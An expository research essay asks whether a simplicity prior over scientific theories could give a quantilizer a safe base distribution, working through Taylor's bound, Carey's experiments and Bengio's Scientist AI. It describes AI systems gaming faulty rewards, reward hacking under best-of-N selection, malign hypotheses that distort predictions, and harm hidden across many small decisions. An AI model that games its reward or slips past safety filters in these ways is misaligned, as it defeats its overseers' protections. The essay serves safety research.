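# Whether a simplicity prior over scientific theories is a safe base distribution for a quantilizer

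## Quantilizers, simplicity priors and the Scientist AI

A quantilizer is a design for an AI system that picks at random among the better options open to it, instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. She wanted to get useful work from a system even if its designers had specified its goals imperfectly. The options come from a probability distribution called the base distribution. Most of the safety comes from this distribution, because if disastrous options are rare in it, a random pick from its better part will rarely be a disaster.

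Taylor's example of such a distribution was human behaviour. Another candidate comes from a separate research programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. Its core is a probability distribution over scientific theories that favours theories which are short and fit the data. A quantilizer could use that distribution because a machine could sample from it, but it is much less obvious that doing so would be safe.

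### Maximizers and quantilizers

The designers of a maximizer write a utility function, which gives every option a number, and the system takes the option with the highest number. Designers can seldom include everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose utility function has no term for causing a crash. *Explained simply quantilizers* compares a person and a maximizer that each have to calculate as many digits of pi as possible within a year. The person will do reasonable things, but the maximizer might take over another supercomputer to get more digits.

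*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several milder versions that have already happened. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast walking instead grew large legs and fell over, which scored well because only speed was measured.

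Carey splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they did not. For ordinary actions, the implicit reward may hardly matter. But an action can reach the top of the ranking either because it is very good or because the explicit reward badly overrates it. A harder search finds more extreme cases of overrating, and a maximizer has no protection against them. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it.

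A quantilizer works like this:

1. Take a base distribution over options.
2. Rank the options by the utility function.
3. Go down the ranking from the top until the options passed so far hold a fraction q of the total probability.
4. Pick one of those options at random, with the same relative odds that they had in the base distribution.

Suppose there are ten trading plans (the numbers are invented). The utility function counts only profit, and the most profitable plan crashes the market. If the base distribution gives each plan a probability of 10%, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks among the five most profitable plans, so each of them, including the crash plan, has a 20% chance of being chosen. Now suppose the base distribution imitates human traders, who almost never try such a plan. The crash plan has a probability of 0.1%, and the other nine share the rest equally.

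| Rule for choosing | Chance of the crash plan, all ten plans equally likely | Chance of the crash plan, human-like base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base distribution (q = 1) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100% | 1% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |

Both columns use the same wrong utility function and differ only in the base distribution. In each, the quantilizer multiplies the probability of any option, including the crash plan, by at most 1/q.

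The fraction q refers to probability, not the number of options, so the cut-off can fall partway through an option. With the human-like distribution and q = 0.5, the crash plan and the next four plans hold about 44.5% of the probability. The sixth plan supplies the remaining 5.5 points, so the quantilizer picks it half as often as each of the four above it. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, but it can still choose only options to which the base distribution gives some probability.

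An alternative to picking actions at random is to maximize utility minus a penalty for strange behaviour. *When to use quantilization* explains that this approach still tends to select one fixed action, which may be the one with a large hidden loss.

Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks, deliberately giving each system a faulty reward. In one task, a one-legged hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. The system trained to maximize the reward leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the maximizers scored well on the faulty reward but badly on the true one, where the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. The experiments were small, with five training runs per method,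 and they are stronger evidence that maximizing a faulty reward goes badly than that quantilizing solves the problem.

Building a quantilizer doesn't require listing every option. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* describe a practical method in which one trains a model to imitate people, draws many samples from it, scores them, and chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction. Anything that produces samples can therefore serve as the base distribution, including a machine that produces theories.

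### Weighing theories by brevity and fit

A theory here is anything written in a fixed language that assigns probabilities to observations, such as a program, a set of equations or a paragraph of exact prose. Its description length is the number of bits needed to write it down. Before anyone looks at the data, the simplicity prior gives a theory of L bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing a particular string of L bits by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The idea is a quantitative form of Occam's razor and goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964.

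In a simple example, an instrument gives one reading a day, high or low, and there are only two theories (again with invented lengths). Under theory A, which takes 10 bits, each reading is high or low with equal chance. Under theory B, which takes 13 bits, the readings alternate, starting with high. The prior weights are 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, for A and 2⁻¹³, or 1/8,192, for B. A therefore starts with eight times the weight of B, or 89% for A and 11% for B when the weights are scaled to add up to one.

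Then five readings arrive: high, low, high, low, high. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that it assigns to the data actually observed. Under A, any particular run of five readings has probability 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. Under B, this run was certain, so the likelihood is 1. The posterior, the distribution over theories after the data, is proportional to prior times likelihood:

- Theory A: 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁻⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵
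- Theory B: 2⁻¹³ × 1 = 2⁻¹³

B now has four times the weight of A, 80% against 20%. After three readings the two would have had equal weight, and after ten that fit the pattern A would have less than 1%. A theory that is three bits longer than another must make the data eight times as probable to have equal weight. A single reading out of sequence would reduce B's likelihood to zero and rule it out. But if two theories assign the same likelihood to everything observed, the shorter one keeps its initial advantage however many readings are taken.

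A theory's length depends on the language used to express it. A concept with its own word in one language may need a paragraph in another. Bengio and colleagues consider the choice of language important, and they leave open whether the Bayesian formalism is neutral enough about the choice of theories. They set no upper limit on length, so that a complicated but true theory isn't excluded, and rely on the prior to keep the weight of long theories low unless the data support them.

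### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to apply this arithmetic to the world at large because of what they think makes advanced AI dangerous. They hold that agency depends on intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness, and that a system needs all three to pose a risk of loss of control. So they keep the intelligence, restrict the system's actions to reporting probabilities, and try to leave out the goals.

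The 2025 design has two parts. One is a world model that generates theories. Each theory is a causal model, which consists of a set of statements in ordinary or formal language and an account of which statements cause which. The world model should generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability, so in the instrument example above it would produce theory B 80% of the time and theory A 20% of the time.

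The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. Ideally, it computes this probability by averaging the predictions of all the theories, weighting each by its posterior. For example, theory B makes a low sixth reading certain and theory A gives it a 50% chance, so the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A system that used only the best theory would have returned 100%. Bengio and colleagues see a safety advantage in averaging. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the average still reflects that prediction, while an arbitrary choice between the explanations may discard it.

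The Scientist AI proposal keeps the world model separate from the inference machine because describing how the world works usually takes a much smaller model than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, yet strong play needs a large neural network. Physics similarly has short equations and enormous simulations. The world model can therefore generate as many made-up examples as the computing budget allows, and the inference machine, itself a neural network, can learn largely from those.

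Sampling theories in the right proportions is hard because nobody can sum the weights of all possible theories, which is the sum needed to scale them to add up to one. In the two-theory example, this took a single addition. Scoring one given theory is far easier, since it takes only that theory's prior and likelihood (though for theories about the real world even the likelihood usually has to be estimated). The proposed tool is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a neural network trained to sample objects in proportion to a score. The network generates theories, a training objective measures the mismatch between its sampling probabilities and the scores, and training reduces that mismatch. If the mismatch reached exactly zero, the network would sample theories from the posterior without anyone having computed the sum.

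This differs from maximizing the score. Given theories with scores of 2⁻¹³ and 2⁻¹⁵, a maximizer always produces the first, while a well-trained GFlowNet produces both, in a ratio of four to one.

It is unclear how close a real network would come to this ideal. Bengio and colleagues compare training to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter. The network may miss a whole group of good theories, as a mapmaker could miss a mountain, and so give them too little probability. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the network every theory that human scientists have already proposed, but this does not help with theories no one has proposed. They also acknowledge that researchers have so far used these methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

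The design has changed since. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor, which estimates the probability of statements, and an Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements relevant to a given question. The Predictor can average over these proposals much as the inference machine averages over theories. A guardrail then withholds answers whose predicted harm is too high. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio and much of his team work, summarizes the design on its *Research* page as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

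The 2025 paper distinguished what people say from what is true, and treated the truth as an unobserved cause for the system to infer. The 2026 paper makes that distinction a formal requirement on the training data. A sentence in a document enters the data as "this author wrote this, on this date", and its truth becomes a separate unknown for the system to estimate, so that it learns about the world and not just about what people write. The paper specifies requirements for this rewriting but no finished algorithm, so the Scientist AI remains a design. Training still targets a posterior, and the prior still gives exponentially more weight to shorter descriptions.

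### Brevity and fit as a source of safety

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected any of them. It then raises the question of where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from.

There is some evidence that a base distribution imitating human behaviour would rarely produce harmful plans. People have traded stocks for centuries and seldom set out to crash the market, so such a distribution will give little weight to plans to crash it. A posterior over theories has no comparable track record. A theory gains weight by being short and by making the observed data probable, and neither criterion accounts for what happens when someone samples the theory and uses it. If dangerous theories do get little weight, that is a by-product of these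 criteria.

Safety could still be a reliable by-product of a simplicity prior. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suppose that, under a broad prior, mechanisms that could sustain a difficult and harmful course of events fill only a small part of the space of models, because most mechanisms lack the coordinated structure required. They offer this as an intuition behind their later assumptions and do not prove it. Malign hypotheses are a reason for doubt. These theories predict past data well but contain a goal-directed process that would distort later predictions, and some of them might be short.

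A quantilizer can only raise the probability of options its base distribution already contains, so any safety it inherits must come from that distribution. It is unclear how much safety a distribution chosen for brevity and fit provides.

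## What the quantilizer guarantee demands of its base distribution

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Taylor proved a limit on how much harm a quantilizer can be expected to do. The limit is a multiple of the expected harm from drawing options directly from the base distribution, and it holds even if the designers chose a terrible utility function. The base distribution must therefore be safe enough that this multiple of its expected harm is still acceptable.

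### The bound and its proof

Write p(a) for the probability of an option a under the base distribution, and Q(a) for its probability under a quantilizer with fraction q. Then Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q, for these reasons:

- If a ranks above the cut-off, it keeps its relative odds. The options that pass hold a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q to make them add up to one, and Q(a) = p(a)/q.
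- If a ranks below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0.
- If the cut-off falls partway through a, only the part above it counts, so Q(a) is at most p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, meaning the harm that the utility function leaves out, and suppose that no cost is negative. The expected cost is each option's cost times its probability, added up over all the options. Since no probability has grown by more than 1/q, neither has the sum:

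Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of its base distribution has at most 10 times that distribution's expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times, as MIRI noted when it announced the paper.

In the trading example, suppose that a crash costs $1 billion and the other plans have no hidden cost. The human-like base distribution gives the crash plan a probability of 0.1%, so its expected cost is $1 million. With q = 0.1, the bound on the quantilizer's expected cost is $10 million. The quantilizer reaches this bound because the faulty utility function ranks the crash plan first. If the crash plan were ranked last, the quantilizer would never pick it. The bound holds even when the utility function is bad because the proof doesn't depend on how the ranking relates to the harm.

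The same formula bounds the probability of a catastrophe. If every catastrophic option has a cost of 1 and every other option has a cost of 0, the expected cost equals that probability. If the base distribution gives catastrophic options a total probability of ε, the quantilizer's chance of picking one is at most ε/q.

### How rare catastrophes have to be

Suppose the base distribution assigns a total probability of one in a million to catastrophic options, and q = 0.01. The chance of a catastrophe is then at most one in 10,000 per draw, but a useful system would make many draws. If the risk per draw is as high as the bound allows, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 independent draws is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and in 10,000 draws it is about 63%.

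The total risk over n draws stays below δ if the catastrophic share is at most qδ/n. The table gives the largest share that keeps the total risk to 1%.

| Fraction q | One draw | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation of the base) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

If the catastrophic share is as large as q, the bound is 100% and gives no protection at all.

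It is hard to know whether a real distribution meets such a standard. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem and describes the acceptable level of risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned up, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly. To be 95% confident by testing that the catastrophic share is below ε, one needs about 3/ε samples in a row without a catastrophe. For a share of one in 10 million, that is 30 million samples, and someone has to be able to tell whether each one is catastrophic. For shares this small, most of the confidence would have to come from an argument about how the distribution arises.

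### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best possible policy for designers who know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its expected value under the base distribution is at most k.

Let t be the largest factor by which a selection rule multiplies any option's base probability. For all the designers know, the whole hidden cost could be on the option that the rule multiplies by t. If that option has base probability p and cost k/p, and every other option costs nothing, the expected cost under the base distribution is k. The rule picks the option t times as often, so its expected cost is tk. The rule's safety in the worst case therefore depends on t.

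Suppose the designers accept multiplying any option's base probability by up to t. They get the most utility by giving the highest-ranked option t times its base probability, then doing the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

For example, with 100 equally likely plans and q = 0.1, a quantilizer gives each of the ten best plans a 10% chance. A rule that gives the top plan 20% and splits the rest equally among the other nine would have slightly higher expected utility. But if the hidden harm is in the top plan, that rule's expected harm is 20 times that of the base distribution, while the quantilizer's is 10 times.

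If a rule picks something to which the base distribution gives zero probability, its hidden loss has no bound. Carey points out that this affects many methods that combine imitation with optimization. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action may have zero probability, so any method that settles on one exact action can then have unlimited hidden loss.

The result depends on the designers not knowing where the harm lies. If they know where some of it lies, they can exclude those options and do better than a plain quantilizer.

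### Hidden benefits and repeated decisions

The assumption that hidden costs are never negative is stronger than it looks, because it rules out hidden benefits, which can make a base distribution look safer than it is. Suppose that nine in ten actions drawn from the base distribution have a hidden benefit of 10 and the rest have a hidden loss of 90. The average loss is then zero. But if the utility function ranks the harmful actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks one of them and loses 90.

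Carey worked out what happens to the guarantee under different assumptions:

- If hidden benefits can't exceed some amount b, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker. The expected hidden loss can be as high as k/q + b(1 − q)/q, where k is now the largest average hidden loss under the base distribution. In the example above, k is 0, b is 10 and q is 0.1, which gives 90.
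- If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with q between 0 and 1.
- If neither has a limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. Any other rule picks some options more often and others less often, and the first group could contain enormous harms which the second group's benefits had cancelled.

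The last case may be realistic. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers do badly if the "ordinary" actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Small everyday choices can have large consequences much later, and people's choices might be harmless on average only because the good consequences offset the bad.

The guarantee also applies to only one decision at a time. If the harm from a series of decisions is the sum of the harm from each, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. But harm can also come from a combination of decisions. Suppose a system picks two numbers between 0 and 1, preferring larger ones, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. If the system quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/8, both numbers come from the top eighth of the range. The base distribution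 would produce such a pair with probability 1/64, so quantilizing has made it 64 times more likely. If the system had instead ranked whole pairs and drawn from the best eighth of them, the factor would have been 8.

If a system quantilizes n choices separately, a combination of them can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution. The same applies to a long plan if the system selects each step separately. Taylor constructed an extreme case in which a trading system buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each option a 50% chance, so no single decision can become more than twice as likely. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. If the system chose its trades to spell out a dangerous program, each trade would look almost harmless. Taylor didn't expect separate quantilizing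 to produce this, but the example shows that adding up the harm from individual decisions can miss nearly all of the harm they do together.

### Other ways of favouring some options

The proof of the bound works for any rule that reweights a base distribution. Suppose the rule gives each option a score w(a), which is never negative, and picks it with probability proportional to p(a)w(a). To make the probabilities add up to one, divide by W, the average score under the base distribution:

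Q(a) = p(a)w(a)/W

The rule therefore multiplies an option's probability by w(a)/W, which is at most the largest score divided by the average score. Call this upper limit the reweighting factor. By the same argument as before, the expected cost under the rule is at most the reweighting factor times the expected cost under the base distribution. A quantilizer gives options above the cut-off a score of 1 and those below it a score of 0 (an option on the cut-off gets a fraction). The largest score is 1 and the average is q, so the factor is 1/q. Bayesian updating has the same form, with the prior as the base distribution and the likelihood as the score.

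A rule can have a very large reweighting factor while barely changing the probabilities of most options. Suppose almost every option scores 1, but options with a total probability of one in a million score 1,000. The average score is about 1.001, so the factor is about 999. The rule raises the total probability of the high-scoring options from one in a million to about one in a thousand. If those options are catastrophic, the rule is about as dangerous as a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

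The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called how to train one an open problem. A common approximation is best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. The system can pick a catastrophic option only if at least one of the N is catastrophic, and the chance of that is at most N times the probability of catastrophic options in the base distribution. Best-of-N therefore has the same upper limit on the chance of catastrophe as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

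*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses best-of-N systems that pick a high-scoring output which a learned safety check wrongly accepts.

The risk depends on how often the base distribution produces unsafe outputs (the catastrophic share) and on how high those outputs score. Their scores determine how close the system comes to the worst case in Taylor's bound.

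*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection by an imperfect score gets stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. If it rises and then falls, the best selection strength is at the peak. But finding the peak takes some information about the true reward, and Taylor's guarantee was meant for designers who don't have that information.

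A robot experiment shows how much results can depend on the score. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's control model proposed 75 candidate actions and a scoring system chose among them. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time and violated safety limits 10.3% of the time. In one test, always taking the top-scoring action raised safe completion to 48.7% and lowered violations to 7.8%. A softer rule, which favoured high scores without always taking the highest, gave 53.0% safe completion and 5.2% violations. Very soft selection lost most of the gain.

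The softer rule's advantage fits the case against maximizing, but Taylor's bound can't explain the robot's safety. With 75 candidates and a 10.3% violation rate in the base distribution, the bound is far above 100%. Selection reduced violations because the scores contained information about safety. A quantilizer's guarantee is meant for cases where nobody can rely on the scores for that information, and in those cases the base distribution has to be much safer than this robot's.

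### Human behaviour as the base

Human behaviour is the usual candidate for a safe base distribution, and it could help in cases besides the stock market. MIRI gives the example of a system whose task is to cure cancer. The system could reduce cancer rates by making more people die of some other disease first, and a badly written utility function might rate this highly. People almost never propose doing this or seizing control of resources, so a quantilizer would rarely choose either.

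Human demonstrations can also make up for gaps in the instructions. Carey's version of the guarantee assumes that the teacher's demonstrations show anything the teacher leaves out of the utility function. Someone who teaches a robot to carry boxes might not write down "don't step on the cat", but will avoid the cat while demonstrating. The teacher's average hidden loss is then small, as the bound requires.

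It is less clear whether a human base distribution would stop a quantilizer from handing its work to a maximizer. MIRI argues that it could, provided the distribution assigns such delegation a very low probability. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both can be right, since quantilizing can raise the probability of building a maximizer by a factor of up to 1/q. How rare that option is to begin with depends on whom the distribution imitates, and it may not be rare for AI researchers, who build optimizing systems as part of their work.

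To build the quantilizers in his experiments, Carey ranked recorded human runs of each task by the faulty reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy the actions in them. The two tasks besides the hopping robot were these:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but the faulty reward measured only how far to the right it was. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish. Carey's 901 demonstrations came from playing the game by hand.
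- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's own score, and the hidden loss came from trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. The maximizer learned to do this. The 380 demonstrations came from an existing collection of human games.

Quantilizing worked best on the hopping task, even though only the pinball task met the conditions of the guarantee. Pinball met them because its hidden reward could never be positive. Carey's explanation is that people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the top-ranked runs really were better. The amount of data may also have mattered. With q = 0.01, the top fraction is about 38 of the roughly 3,800 hopping runs, but only about four pinball games.

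These experiments provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. A few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations are too few to show whether one action in a million is disastrous, and the networks only approximated the quantilizer in the proof. The experiments are better evidence about whether the top of a human distribution is worth imitating.

### Gaining power by leaving the trusted distribution

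Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing offers little beyond the model that supplies the base distribution. He considers asking a language model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would accomplish some task. A single sample is about as safe as a random good person and no more capable, though there is some risk of getting a person who only believes they are good. Such a model is very unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either.

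Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes the results more powerful by making them less typical. The model might imitate a biologist on the best day of their life, a biologist more capable than any now alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Asking the model to imitate an unusually capable person has a similar effect. In Jermyn's view, a quantilizer can't be more powerful or useful than its base model without also being more dangerous.

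Jermyn adds that the method takes a lot of computing power for what it achieves. Picking from the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples and narrows the choice by log₂(1/q) bits, so a hundred samples give fewer than 7 bits and a million give about 20. He suspects that the computing power would be better used on a larger model with more training.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a trusted distribution, not to make generative models safer. The commenter said they are meant for cases where the trusted distribution really is safe and the task needs only mild selection. The commenter thought training a second model on the selected outputs might avoid the drawback, and worried more that the original distribution might be unsafe.

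Another reply held that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Carey's proofs instead require a limit on hidden benefits and a small average hidden cost under the base distribution. A single action can therefore have an enormous cost, as long as it is rare enough under that distribution to keep the average small.

A third suggestion was to improve the model gradually by training it on its own outputs, so that the quality of its typical work rises. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump to imitating a deceptive AI, but he found it plausible that the gradual path could also lead to a dangerous model. The bound gives another reason for caution, because its factors multiply across rounds. If each round trains the model to reproduce the best tenth of its previous outputs, three rounds can make an option 1,000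 times as likely as it was under the original human distribution.

Jermyn's trade-off is real, but its severity depends on the base distribution. Suppose options good enough for the task have a total share u of the base distribution, and catastrophic options have a share ε. Setting q = u means every draw is good enough by the utility function, and the chance of a catastrophe is at most ε/u. If one human plan in 100 is adequate and one in a billion is catastrophic, the risk is at most one in 10 million per draw. If only one plan in a billion is adequate, the bound is 100%. The catastrophic share therefore has to be small compared with the share of useful options, and it can be too large even when catastrophes are extremely rare.

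## What a catastrophic option is when the options are theories

An action can be judged by the harm it does, but a theory does no harm until someone uses it. An account of how a virus mutates might help one laboratory design a vaccine and another make the virus more contagious. The theory therefore has no single level of harm that determines whether it belongs in the catastrophic set.

Taylor's bound can still apply to theories if the designers decide in advance how the system will use them. Suppose the system draws a theory, derives an action from it by a fixed procedure, and carries out the action. The theory's cost is then the expected harm from that action, and the proof still works because it requires only that each option have a non-negative cost. A different procedure would give the same theories different costs, which could change the catastrophic share even if the distribution over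 theories stayed the same.

### Four routes from a theory to harm

Some theories are dangerous because they are true. Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a user could exploit the Scientist AI to design bioweapons, improve explosive devices or generate propaganda tailored to influence an election. It makes sense to ask how much total probability such theories have, but we should not want it to be low. Evidence raises the probability of a true theory whatever its uses, and a harm filter depends on true theories gaining probability in this way.

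Suppose a virus experiment has a 10% chance of causing an outbreak if a certain theory of mutation is true, and no chance otherwise. A harm filter blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of harm. If the evidence gives the theory a weight of 90%, the estimated risk is 9% and the filter blocks the experiment. If the designers had lowered the theory's weight to 0.1% because it was dangerous, the estimate would be 0.01% and the experiment would go ahead. Designers should make it rare for the theory to be released to people who would misuse it, rather than lower the theory's weight.

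A false theory can do harm by making a dangerous action look safe. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio counts confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things we can't risk from a superintelligent AI. Theories that make such predictions should have low probability, but it is hard to say which theories these are, because almost every theory is wrong about something and most errors don't matter. A theory that is slightly wrong about a solvent's boiling point is harmless until someone uses it to set a safety valve. Which theories count as catastrophic therefore depends on the decision being made.

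Bengio calls hypotheses that remain compatible with the data "plausible hypotheses", and he supposes that they include a correct one, or at least the best one that people could assemble from known theories. One could then define the catastrophic set for a decision as the plausible hypotheses that imply a much lower risk than the correct one does. This definition is clear, but using it to measure the catastrophic share requires knowing which hypothesis is correct.

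A malign hypothesis is the closest match to Taylor's catastrophic option. It contains a process that would distort predictions, which makes it dangerous in many uses, so it should have as little probability as possible. Its probability depends partly on how many extra bits it takes to describe that process. But not every theory that describes a malicious agent should be treated this way, because the world contains fraudsters and hackers, and a theory that left them out would predict badly.

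Bengio and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, arguing that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If it models such an agent correctly, it assigns a high probability to the harm the agent does, which makes the harm filter more likely to withhold an answer. They add that if an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate, people could detect it by asking the system to explain the data.

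This is a good reply for theories that predict the agent's harm, but it doesn't work for a theory that fits all the past data and gives a low probability to a harm that would occur, because such a theory makes the filter less cautious. Bengio and colleagues attribute the remaining danger to a trained network that departs from the posterior, but the posterior itself could give some weight to a theory like this.

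The last route to harm runs through experiments and plans that a system generates from its theories. Here the options are actions again, so Taylor's requirement is both meaningful and desirable. The probability of a plan depends on the theories and on what the generator does with each of them:

p(plan) = Σ p(theory) × p(plan | theory)

Keeping malign theories rare is not enough to keep catastrophic plans rare, because accurate theories can lead to them too. An accurate theory of chemistry could, for example, lead to a cheap industrial process that poisons a river. If a malign theory has a weight of 0.1% and always leads to a catastrophic plan, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of such a plan. If accurate theories hold the other 99.9% and lead to a catastrophic plan 1% of the time, they add almost 1 percentage point, about ten times as much.

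### The argument that a predictor proposes nothing

There is a good argument that Taylor's requirement doesn't apply to the Scientist AI. In the 2025 design, the inference machine reports how probable an answer is rather than choosing one. Given the prior and the data, each query has one correct probability, and a perfectly trained inference machine can only return that. A quantilizer needs a set of options, a ranking and a random draw, and the inference machine has none of these. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will carry ten tonnes, there is no top 10% of answers to draw from, so the factor of 1/q doesn't apply.

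The 2026 design keeps this feature. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Predictor that models the world as it is and is never trained to act. On this view, the important question is whether its probabilities are accurate.

The argument depends on each query having only one correct answer. Bengio and colleagues consider this critical, because a hidden process could influence events by choosing among several equally correct answers. Their 2025 paper identifies two situations in which this could happen:

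- A question may assume something impossible. A conditional probability is the probability that two things are both true, divided by the probability of the one assumed. If the assumption has zero probability, the calculation is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective.
- A prediction may affect what it predicts. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail would start a run on the bank, while a forecast that it will survive would keep depositors calm. Either forecast would come true.

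They propose rejecting contradictory questions and asking about a hypothetical world in which the system's answer has no influence. Their 2026 paper allows several self-consistent forecasts and leaves the choice between them to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor. The scaffold must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

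A larger difficulty is that people will want plans as well as probabilities. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that requests for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-directed systems, even without a reward function. Sampling plans with high probability might resemble maximizing a reward, and if a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, the plans might exploit loopholes in those rules.

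A system can produce this effect without having a goal, just by computing conditional probabilities correctly. Suppose a user asks for a plan on the assumption that it succeeded. The system then weights each plan by its chance of success. If the average chance of success is one in a million, this can make a plan up to a million times more probable, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q equal to one in a million.

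Critics in online discussions of the 2025 paper object more generally that calling outputs "predictions" doesn't make them harmless. One argues that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes an agent once someone treats its outputs as moves, even though the model hasn't changed. Another imagines asking how to cure cancer and getting a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it.

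A defender of the approach replied that powerful agents are worrying because training selects outputs that cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent those outcomes. The defender said a question-answering system's answers depend on what is true, so the outcomes change if people respond to the answers differently. Another participant agreed for answers that are only loosely connected to what people do, but expected many users to apply answers directly, for instance by asking what code a robot should run and then installing it.

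The defender's reply is a strong answer to the charge that a predictor is secretly an agent, but it doesn't address Taylor's requirement, which applies whether or not the base distribution has goals. A hat full of written plans has no goals, but drawing a plan from it and carrying it out is still dangerous if too many of the plans are catastrophic.

Parts of the Scientist AI propose things. Bengio's *AI Scientists* (2023) described AIs that "just propose scientific theories" and don't act in the world. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a system that relies on its generator for creative thought. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a user could also build an agent around the system by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers.

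Bengio now hopes to deliberately build agents from the design. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, he believes that the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch, a Predictor that forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer that compares the forecasts with safety thresholds before allowing the installation. The scaffold's distribution over actions is the base distribution in Taylor's sense. The distribution over theories affects safety through the forecasts, and its effect depends on how the system combines the theories.

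### Averaging and sampling

Suppose a bad theory has weight w and gives some event a probability of p₁, while the other theories together give it p₀. The average is:

(1 − w)p₀ + wp₁ = p₀ + w(p₁ − p₀)

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bad theory with weight w moves the average probability by at most w. For example, a theory with a weight of 0.001 can change the average by at most 0.001, however wrong it is.

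A system that samples one theory for each decision and acts on it will follow the same bad theory completely, but only once in 1,000 decisions on average. The chance that it does so at least once in 5,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If following the theory once is enough for a catastrophe, a weight of 0.001 is far too high.

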